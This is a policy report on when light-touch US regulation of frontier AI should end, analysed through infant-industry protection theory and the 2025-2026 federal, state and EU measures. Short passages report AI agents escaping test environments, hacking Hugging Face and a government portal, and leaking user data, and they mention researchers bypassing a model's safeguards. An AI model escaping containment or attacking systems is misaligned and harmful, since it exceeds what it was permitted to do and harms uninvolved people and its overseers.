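# When Should the Light-Touch Regulation of Frontier AI End? Lessons from Infant-Industry Protection

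## What does it mean to call frontier AI an infant industry?

The infant-industry argument, an old one in trade economics, holds that a young industry deserves temporary protection because it will eventually no longer need it. The people who first made the argument were thinking of factories facing foreign competition. In the 2020s, politicians and analysts began to make a similar argument about artificial intelligence, and therefore about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They say governments should hold off on binding rules for now because such rules could stunt an industry that has barely started.

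President Donald Trump compared the AI industry to a baby in a speech to a mostly technology-business audience at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington on July 23, 2025 (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2025). "Right now it's a beautiful baby that's born," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025). He said the country had to let the baby thrive and could not stop it with politics or with "foolish rules and even stupid rules".

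His next words were "we want to have rules, but they have to be smart", and a minute earlier he had acknowledged that the technology brings peril as well as progress. Much of his complaint was about the states. He argued that if fifty states regulate AI, companies end up obeying the strictest one, so a single federal standard should override them all, which lawyers call preemption. Even some in the industry objected to that part. Michigan Public's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025), an NPR report, quotes the AI developer Anthropic, which shared the worry about a patchwork of laws but opposed blocking the states "if the federal government fails to act".

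Trump did not say in that passage when the baby would be old enough for ordinary rules. But the comparison implies that such a time will come, since people shield babies expecting them to grow up. It leaves open when the industry will have grown up and how anyone outside it would know.

The answer matters because frontier AI is already under light-touch regulation. In a light-touch regime, or hands-off period, an industry is subject to general law and voluntary commitments but has few binding rules of its own. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute the week after the midterm elections, Londono (2026) described an administration that still wants a light touch and a new Congress that is keen to regulate. Any bill would have to survive the president's veto.

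### The argument in one example

Suppose a country buys all its bicycles from a foreign firm that has made them for thirty years and sells them at $100. A new local company has inexperienced workers and few suppliers, so its first bicycles cost $130 to make. After five years of steady production, its cost would fall to $90. Economists use the term "learning by doing" for the fall in cost, or the gain in knowledge, that comes from producing or using something. But the company needs sales to get that practice, and nobody will buy its bicycles at $130.

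A government can break the circle with a tariff, which is a tax on imported goods. A $35 tariff raises the price of the foreign bicycle from $100 to $135, so the local company can sell its own for $130. The government could instead use taxpayers' money to pay the company a subsidy of $30 a bicycle, which would let it match the foreign price of $100. With the tariff, buyers bear the cost. If the country buys 10,000 bicycles a year, paying $130 instead of $100 for five years costs buyers an extra $1.5 million. If the price then settles at $90, they save $100,000 a year and recover the extra cost in fifteen years, ignoring interest.

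All of this assumes that the company learns to lower its costs. Once it can match the foreign price without help, the government removes the tariff and the company has graduated. Graduation is the point at which a company or industry loses special protection because it has met stated criteria. But the company's cost may stay at $125. Then the owners, the workers and the town's representative all have a reason to keep the tariff, and everyone else still can't buy the bicycle for $100.

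One precaution is to include a sunset clause from the start, so that the law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This differs from graduation because the date arrives whether or not the protected company has learned to make its product cheaply.

### Where it came from

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, sent Congress his *Report on Manufactures* in December 1791. The House of Representatives had asked him how to promote manufacturing, especially of military and other essential supplies, so that the country would not depend on foreigners for them. He began with the case against government support, which was that America had abundant land and few workers, so it should farm and buy its manufactures from Europe. On this view, people pursuing their own interests would find the most profitable work without help, while tariffs would raise prices and give a favoured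 few a virtual monopoly. Hamilton conceded that this argument would have great force if all nations traded freely.

Other countries did not trade freely, and Hamilton thought new industries faced other obstacles too. People stick to the work they know, and investors fear untried projects. A country that has already perfected a trade also has a head start, and Hamilton judged it "in most cases impracticable" for "recent establishments" to compete on equal terms with another country's "long matured establishments". He thought the greatest obstacle was that foreign governments subsidised the newcomers' competitors.

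He conceded that protection might raise prices at first. But he argued that once enough domestic producers had mastered the trade, competition among them would push prices below the old import price, and this lasting fall would "always" amply make up for the temporary increase. "Always" is too strong, because the bicycle buyers wait fifteen years to recover their money, and if the cost stays at $125, they never recover it.

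Hamilton liked subsidies, which he called bounties. He reasoned that a 1 percent duty on the foreign article, paid to the domestic maker as a bounty, does as much as a 2 percent duty alone, because it raises the foreign price and lowers the domestic one. Another of his tools, exempting raw materials from duty, is closer to the argument about AI. He generally favored this exemption for manufacturing, above all for new establishments, because it was hardly ever wise to add "fiscal burthens" to the difficulties a new manufacture already has. The exemption helps the young producer by sparing it a burden, without acting against its foreign rival. Once a manufacture had matured, Hamilton thought, the finished product could generally bear the tax.

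The German economist Friedrich List turned the case for protection into a theory of national development. He lived in the United States from 1825 to 1835, while free traders and protectionists fought over tariffs in and outside Congress, and he later wrote that the stay had been crucial to his thinking (Etges, *Discovering and Promoting Economic Nationalism*). In the preface to *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), List described how he came to doubt free-trade doctrine and concluded that it was true only if every nation practised it. He argued that free competition benefited two advanced nations when their industries were at nearly the same level. A nation that had fallen behind, but had the means to catch up, must first build its own strength "in order to fit herself" for that competition.

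In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Friedrich List and Manufacturing Power*, List acknowledged that a nation must give up some present advantages to secure future ones. He argued that no new manufacturing power could rise without protection if it had to compete freely with one that had long been strong. He also wanted Germany to abolish the tariffs between its own states and adopt one commercial policy towards foreigners. Trump's complaint about fifty state rulebooks is somewhat similar.

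Both men thought the help should last only for a limited time, and both were writing for countries that were behind. The AI version of the argument differs on the second point. Trump told the same audience, "We're way ahead and we want to stay that way," and cited OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia as proof that America is "impossible to beat", Michigan Public reported. An industry in that position has no mature foreign rival to catch up with, though it may have a rival behind it.

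That fear supports a separate argument, that a nation must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical law article, calls this claim the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes it. The article questions whether a lead in AI lasts, whether regulation really impedes innovation and whether deregulation makes a country more secure. It concludes that the sacrifice fails on national-security grounds, which are the grounds its advocates rely on. Whatever its merits, the race argument has no built-in end point. The infant-industry argument justifies protection only until the industry matures, but the race argument applies for as long as a rival keeps competing. A politician who combines the two can therefore defend light regulation however mature the industry becomes.

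### Three things that may be young

People who call AI young may be talking about the companies, about the technology, or about the knowledge of how to make it safe.

The case for sparing young companies from regulation is that they have less money and fewer staff to comply with it. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* argues that start-ups are the least able to bear the burden, and that large incumbents often welcome regulation because they can readily absorb the cost and their smaller competitors cannot. Cato adds that rules tied to model size or computing power favour large companies over newcomers who might find more efficient methods. This is a reasonable worry about start-ups, but it gives little reason to spare Google. It may even count against sparing the largest developers, since a company that can readily absorb the cost of a rule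 cannot claim exemption as an infant. A defender of the light touch can still reply that the rules would entrench those same companies, but that is an argument about competition, and it would hold however old they were.

A technology can be young even when the companies making it are not. Trump described AI this way in the same speech, saying "We're still in the earliest days" of a great technological revolution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. The worry is that rules written for one year's AI will fit the next year's badly. Thierer (2025), writing for the free-market think tank R Street in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, responded to this kind of concern. In April 2025 he proposed a "learning period moratorium" against premature AI regulation to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.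 A learning period is temporary protection, at least in name, which makes the proposal one of the closest relatives of the infant-industry argument in the AI debate. Senator Ted Cruz championed a version of it, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans dropped from a budget bill in 2025. That version set a time limit but did not specify what the industry or Congress was supposed to have learned by the end of it.

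Another kind of knowledge is how to make AI safe, which is partly legal and partly technical. On the legal side, the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* argues that AI innovation is at too early a stage to settle who should be liable for harm and what evidence courts should require, and that much of the right level of regulation should be worked out through court cases. The technical side is developers' ability to keep their systems within bounds, and incidents in 2026 cast doubt on it. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, unreleased models escaped from their test environments inside frontier AI companies and attempted cyberattacks. In one case, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace of development. By November, scholars at Harvard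 Law School were debating how government should respond to the Hugging Face attack, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026).

The break-in was an external cost, meaning harm to people other than the producer and its customers. Hugging Face was harmed as the target of an attack, not as a buyer of OpenAI's product. OpenAI admitted that its agents also entered the Australian government's nonpublic Medicare portal, which is another external cost. It also admitted that its agents had leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, but those users were customers, so that harm is not strictly external.

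In the bicycle example, the country knowingly pays extra for a beginner's bicycles while the beginner learns. But a beginner's mistakes with AI agents can harm people who neither bought anything nor agreed to the risk. This makes immature safety knowledge an awkward argument for holding off on regulation. Lawmakers have some reason to wait if nobody yet knows which rules work, but some reason not to if nobody yet knows how to keep the systems under control. Winter and Bullock acknowledge both considerations in *Radical Optionality*. They expect regulating AI well to be unusually hard, even compared with regulating earlier technologies, which had mixed results. They also warn that people tend to notice exponential growth too late to respond effectively, citing epidemiologists who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less prevalent than flu.

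The companies, the technology and the safety knowledge can mature at different times. A developer's revenue may be evidence that the company has matured, but not that it can contain its agents. The technology may stabilize while the law on who pays for its accidents remains unsettled. Anyone who defends light-touch regulation on the grounds that AI is young should therefore specify what is young, because that determines what evidence would justify ending it.

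### Who makes which part of the comparison

In the AI debate, Trump compared AI to a baby and warned about foolish rules and foreign rivals. Thierer called for a learning period, the Cato Institute argued that regulation would overburden start-ups, and the American Action Forum argued that it is too soon to settle liability.

The rest is this report's own analogy: the reading of those claims through Hamilton and List, the treatment of freedom from binding rules as protection comparable to a tariff, the idea of graduation for frontier AI developers, and the distinction between three kinds of youth. Supporters of the light touch need not accept any of it, and some may think a light touch right for a mature industry too. The Cato Institute credits the American light touch towards technology, and the internet in particular, with helping to make seven of the world's ten most valuable companies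 American, which sounds more like support for a permanent policy than for a temporary one. Some critics reject the light touch even now. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden, told NPR that the Trump administration was casting away the very things that assure the public AI is safe. Her objection was not about how long the policy should last. The question of when to end the light touch therefore applies to people who defend it on the ground that AI is young.

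## What rules do frontier AI developers face now, and what are they spared?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute in the United States sets safety rules for frontier AI developers. Developers can train and sell a model without a license, and no federal law requires them to test it first. But California and the European Union already impose duties on them, and New York and Illinois will do so from January. In June, the federal government also used an export-control letter to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

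General law also covers some uses of AI. In medicine, for example, the Food and Drug Administration regulates AI products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the United States regulates a model mostly where a specialist agency already regulates the product built on it. The general-purpose model behind software that reads hospital scans may therefore have no federal regulator, even though the software does.

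### From the moratorium to the June order

The House of Representatives narrowly passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation on May 22, 2025, as part of Trump's budget bill. It would have overridden existing laws in California, Colorado, Illinois, New York and Utah and more than 1,000 pending state bills, according to the law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. States could still have applied general laws to AI if those laws treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. The moratorium did not replace the state rules with federal safety rules, so frontier AI developers would have faced little beyond general law for a fixed ten years.

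Supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one without votes from the minority party, but the Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1 (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Attorneys general of both parties from 40 states had opposed it, and Goodwin noted that senior Republican senators and conservative think tanks were worried about federal overreach.

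Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). "We remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution," he wrote, putting the claim that the industry is young into an official document. He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and ordered action against the most onerous state laws "until such a national standard exists". The campaign against the states was therefore set to end when a federal standard arrived, regardless of how mature the industry was.

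A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and money:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list the onerous laws, and states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
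- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. The exceptions did not include laws on the safety of frontier models, though the advisers could add others.

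Little of this had happened by June 22, 2026, when Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed progress. Only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Its task force had one success, in Colorado, where Elon Musk's xAI had sued on April 9 to block a law against algorithmic discrimination. The department joined the case two weeks later, the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days after that. But the Colorado law was about biased decisions, and California's law on frontier models stayed in force. Jung concluded that lawsuits, which can challenge only one law at a time, would not stop the states.

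By then the administration was itself worried about what the newest models could do. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), an executive order mostly about cybersecurity. It directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government.

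Trump included a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal forum Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The Commerce Department relied on an existing statute ten days after he signed the order.

### The June export controls

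Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12. From then on, it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos was more capable at hacking, and Fable was the public version, built on Mythos with added safeguards. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

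The government acted after hearing that researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

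On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic promised to find and fix security risks itself, report malicious use to the government and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable came back the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

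It is doubtful that the department had the authority. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as not being an export. The department also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and extended it to every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses another problem. The regulations cover foreigners inside the United States only if technology is "released" to them, and a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the code or the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

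The government's best reply is probably that giving access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay doubts that this argument would succeed, because the same regulations exempt the machine-readable version of a program even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

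A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The underlying statute is still in force. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Trump administration's withdrawal of a Biden-era rule on exporting model weights did not change it. If courts accept the department's reading, the government could do the same to any developer without asking Congress, but if they reject it, the government loses the one compulsory tool it used in June.

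### The September accord

Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, during training and use, and to stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor are to check separately that these controls work. A committee of independent directors is then to receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

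None of this is law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, an official hint that the hands-off period could end. They set no date or condition for this.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The promise about the boards is weaker, because the companies only "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by the same day (White House, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline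 for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, Stan notes, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no completed audit.

### State and European law

The binding rules written for frontier AI developers come from outside the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury observed in June that states including New York and California were still legislating on frontier models while Washington debated whether to stop them.

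California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report safety concerns, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The law lets developers choose their own tests and decide how much risk is acceptable.

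New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. It too requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Illinois will therefore require one of the things the six companies promised the White House. These laws apply only to developers above a certain size, so they spare most start-ups.

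The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, and providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission has judged it adequate. Providers that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements.

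Those duties began for new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The law set an end date for this short light-touch period, and it ended on time. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

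### What Congress may add

In September, senators were drafting a bill much stronger than the accord. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and would override state AI laws.

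That would free developers from the differing state rules they complain about, but it would also let the federal government stop a release, by a legal route that Anthropic did not have in June. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Another draft, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would override state laws on model development for three years.

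The other two Senate negotiators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, were majority leader and chairman of the Commerce Committee. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, so Klobuchar's party will set the terms. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas oblige companies to answer questions but do not make models safer. Trump could still veto any bill.

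### Does the United States already license frontier models?

Some critics, and some people in the industry, argue that the United States now has a licensing regime in practice, despite what Trump wrote in the June order. Their evidence comes mostly from that month. Anthropic needed a license for Fable and Mythos. When the Commerce Department dropped the requirement, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 partners approved by the government. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that a senior AI executive told Politico the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime". The comparison with Europe is inaccurate, because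 developers there do not need a license to release a model.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had really set up involuntary preapproval, and that the two cases proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

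Licensing normally means that nobody may sell a product without permission, and that applicants can find out what they must do to get it. The June cases fit this only partly. The letter went to one company, arrived when Fable was already on sale, and restricted only foreigners' access. OpenAI received a request, not an order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and suggested that the administration was using the law against a company it had been feuding with over military uses of AI. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the government also asked OpenAI to hold back.

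OpenAI's compliance is some evidence that the voluntary requests are hard to refuse. Companies had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, and industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid to press the White House for clarity because lobbying too hard might bring export controls on them too.

The administration reportedly completed its framework for covered frontier models in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't read the rules to settle whether the government has a licensing system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The fairest conclusion is that the government controlled the release of two companies' strongest models in June 2026 and that developers have reason to think it could do so again, but that a licensing system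 is unproven.

In the first year and a half of the hands-off period, developers had no published federal duties but still faced sudden intervention, which may be worse for some companies. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process". His members might find a stated rule easier to live with than an unstated one.

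The table shows where the main obligations stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and incident reports | Binding | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
| Evaluation of the most powerful models by their developers | Binding | European Union |
| Independent audit | Binding from 2028 in Illinois; otherwise voluntary | Illinois law; September accord |
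| Internal controls and board oversight | Voluntary | September accord |
| Government access before release | Voluntary on paper | June 2 executive order |
| License to release a model | Absent as a general rule | The Commerce Department required export licenses for two models in June 2026 |
| Mandatory testing under federal law | Absent | Senate negotiators disagreed over who should run tests |
| Special federal liability for frontier AI | Absent | General law applies; the Senate draft would add a duty of care |

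## What test must temporary protection pass?

Neither the 2025 moratorium nor Trump's December 2025 order included a test of whether the AI industry had matured. Economists have worked on this problem since Hamilton's day and have proposed tests for both starting and ending protection.

### The rules of Hamilton and List

Hamilton thought subsidies were justifiable and often necessary for new manufactures, but almost always questionable for "manufactures long established". He reasoned that if an industry still needs public money after many years, some natural obstacle is presumably holding it back, so long dependence is evidence against the industry. He did not say how many years make a manufacture long established.

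He came closer to a measurable condition in a passage about cloth. He favored a duty on imported white cottons and linens, to protect American weavers. The duty would hurt the American printers who bought white cloth to decorate, so he wanted the government to refund it to them. He wrote that the refund would lose its purpose once American weavers could supply all the cloth the printers needed. An official could check that by comparing the weavers' supply with the printers' demand.

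Hamilton, however, would generally ban rival imports only after a domestic industry had made enough progress, and spread to enough producers, for competition at home to keep prices reasonable. By that reasoning, a mature industry might qualify for stronger protection than a new one.

List assumed that a country lacked the basic conditions for an industry if the industry could not start with a duty of 40 to 60 percent and could not later keep going with one of 20 to 30 percent. If an imported bicycle sells for $100 before the tariff, a local company would have to be able to start when the tariff raised the import's price to between $140 and $160, and later survive when the price was between $120 and $130. A company whose costs stayed at $125 per bicycle would survive with a 30 percent duty but close with a 20 percent one.

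So a government can use List's percentages to decide when to give up on a hopeless industry, but not when to remove a successful one's tariff. A company could need a 20 percent duty forever and still satisfy him. He thought France, once its manufacturing was strong enough, should gradually return to "a moderate system of protection" and let in some foreign competition to keep its manufacturers alert. He didn't derive the percentages from anything, and he wrote that theory cannot settle how far duties should rise or fall, because that depends on the country. He also thought an industry might fall short because of its surroundings. A government could supply missing roads or skilled workers fairly easily, but poor education or insecure justice would be much harder to fix.

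List wanted governments to fix the scale of duties in advance and keep to it, because investors who feared an early cut would not build factories. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say had accepted protection for a branch of industry that would pay its own way within a few years. List called it ridiculous to give a nation only a few years to perfect a great industry, as if the nation were a shoemaker's apprentice.

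### Mill's condition and Bastable's

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), treated most protection as waste but made an exception for young industries. He argued that one country often outdoes another in a trade only because it started sooner. The newcomer may be equally or better suited to the work, but its costs are highest at the beginning. Private investors will not accept certain losses so that "their successors may be benefited by their ruin". A temporary tariff may then be the least inconvenient way for a nation to pay for the experiment.

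Mill accepted a tariff only if there was good reason to expect the industry to manage without it after a time. He thought producers should get long enough for "a fair trial" of what they can do, and should never be allowed to expect more. He wanted a strict time limit, with the duty falling gradually in the later years, and compared the arrangement to a patent, which expires on a known date whether or not the invention has made any money.

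Mill reasoned similarly about the Navigation Laws, which had favored English ships over foreign ones. He thought the laws were probably justified when the Dutch could carry goods more cheaply and England needed trained sailors for its navy. Once English ships could compete on equal terms, he saw no reason to keep them.

Mill later gave up on tariffs as the means of helping new industries. The Spectator's *Mill on Infant Industries* (1911), a letter from a reader, quotes two letters that Mill sent to Australia. In the first, sent to New South Wales in 1868, Mill said that a temporary tariff could still be the fairest kind of help if everyone understood that it was temporary, but that he almost despaired of this ever happening. In the second, sent to Queensland in 1869, he wrote that protection was in danger of "perpetuating itself through the private interests it enlists". He now preferred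 other forms of public aid, even though he thought them less suitable in themselves. The reader argued that Mill had changed his mind for practical reasons, not theoretical ones, which seems right because Mill said in the 1869 letter that he still thought his original opinion well grounded.

In *The Commerce of Nations* (1891), the Irish economist Charles Francis Bastable put the burden of proof on whoever wants the protection. They must show that the industry will eventually support itself, which is Mill's condition, and that the eventual gain will exceed the losses along the way, which Bastable added. He wanted each year's losses counted, with interest on those of earlier years. Economists call the two conditions the Mill–Bastable test.

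Without interest, buyers in the bicycle example recovered their $1.5 million in fifteen years. At 5 percent interest, their losses grow to about $1.66 million by the end of the fifth year, and savings of $100,000 a year take another 36 years to pay them off. At 6 percent, a year's interest is more than a year's savings, so buyers never recover the money. The company passes Mill's condition, because it makes bicycles for $10 less than its foreign rival and needs no tariff, but at 6 percent it fails Bastable's condition.

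Bastable expected most proposals to fail if somebody did the calculation carefully, but he doubted that anybody would. It would be left to a legislature that was poorly equipped for it and open to influence from producers. Even afterwards the answer might be unclear, because an industry that thrived under a tariff might have thrived without one. The editor of The Spectator made the same point in reply to the reader's letter, noting that many kinds of factories had grown up in the western United States without protection against the established manufacturers of New England.

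Bastable also thought the argument could apply only to new industries that faced some special obstacle because of national borders. In an advanced country such as England or the United States, he argued, people who introduced new processes had to bear the risk themselves, or there would be "no check on rash and improvident enterprises". By that standard, a new American industry that already leads the world would not qualify for protection.

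### Who benefits from the learning?

*Mill and Infant Industry* (Negishi, 2014) describes modern economists' criticisms of the Mill–Bastable test. The best-known is from Murray Kemp's 1960 article, *The Mill–Bastable Infant Industry Dogma*. Kemp argued that an industry that meets both conditions still doesn't need protection unless the learning also benefits someone other than the firm that pays for it.

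Suppose the bicycle company can keep its methods secret. Once its cost per bicycle has fallen to $90, it can keep charging $100 and earn $100,000 a year, which buyers would otherwise have saved. Its owners then face the same losses and gains as the country did, losing $300,000 a year for five years and gaining $100,000 a year after that. They can make the investment without a tariff if it is worth making, and the country should not make it for them if it isn't.

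The answer changes if the company's workers can leave and set up rival firms with what they have learned. Competition then pushes the price down to $90. Buyers get their savings, but the company never recovers its $1.5 million. Anyone who foresees this will wait for somebody else to go first, so the industry may never start even though the country would gain from it. Economists call this kind of benefit external, because it falls outside the firm, and they call the leak of knowledge between firms a spillover.

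Mill's remark about successors and ruin suggests that he had something like this in mind. Sidgwick later described the case more directly in his own *Principles of Political Economy*. The community's eventual gain might repay the cost of the tariff even though no private investor could expect the first outlay to pay. Kemp made this a condition for protection. High initial costs are therefore not enough. *L'industrie naissante et la protection* (1972), an article in *L'Actualité économique*, says explicitly of tariffs that a beginner's higher costs, compared with those of established foreign producers, do not by themselves show that protecting it would be efficient.

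Kemp's reasoning assumes that a company with good prospects can borrow enough to survive its early losses. Banks may refuse, especially if they can't judge a trade that is new to the country. But then the problem is a shortage of credit, which a loan would address more directly than a tariff. List himself suggested that a government might do better to give enterprising people interest-free loans than subsidies.

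### Will a tariff produce the learning?

Robert Baldwin went further in a 1969 article, *The Case against Infant-Industry Tariff Protection*, arguing that even where knowledge leaks to other firms, a tariff may not encourage anyone to acquire it.

Suppose a firm must spend $400,000 to discover a cheaper way of welding bicycle frames, and any other firm can copy the method free. The government imposes a $35 tariff on each imported bicycle. This raises the price that all local producers can charge, including copiers, so more firms enter the trade. Competition among them then lowers the price to what it costs a copier to make a bicycle. The firm that made the discovery gets the same price as everyone else but has also spent $400,000. The tariff therefore encourages firms to produce bicycles without giving them any more reason to pay for the discovery.

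Baldwin proposed subsidizing discovery itself by paying the first firms to look for better techniques. Hamilton had similarly proposed rewards for inventions and prizes for unusual skill, as well as subsidies for ordinary output. In the podcast episode *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade*, Panagariya, a trade economist, calls Baldwin's article the last very important contribution to the debate. He credits the Nobel laureate James Meade with first distinguishing gains that stay inside a firm from gains that spread beyond it, and Baldwin with showing that the argument for protection can fail even when gains spread.

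The objection is strongest when firms must deliberately pay for knowledge, as they do for research. It is weaker when they learn simply by making the product, because a tariff that leads them to make more bicycles also leads them to learn more. Anyone who asks for protection should therefore be able to explain how the industry learns, as well as how much.

### The test as a sum

In *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, Melitz (2005) turned the Mill–Bastable test into a calculation that a government could in principle carry out. He imagined a young domestic industry with many competing firms and a mature foreign industry whose costs no longer change. Buyers regard the two industries' products as similar but not necessarily identical. Whatever one domestic firm learns, the others learn at once, and none of it crosses the border. This is the most extreme version of Kemp's condition.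 No firm takes account of what the others learn from its output, so without help they all produce too little.

In the model, cost depends on cumulative output, the total number of units the industry has ever made. The cost falls as output accumulates, until it reaches a floor and learning stops. An industry that shuts down for a year learns nothing that year, because time alone doesn't lower the cost.

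Suppose a larger bicycle industry starts with a cost of $100 a bicycle, which falls in a straight line to $60 over the first 10 million bicycles. After 5 million, it is $80. Melitz finds that, if interest is small enough to ignore, the best subsidy at any moment is the gap between the present cost and the final cost. So the government should pay $40 towards the first bicycle, $20 towards the five-millionth and nothing after the ten-millionth.

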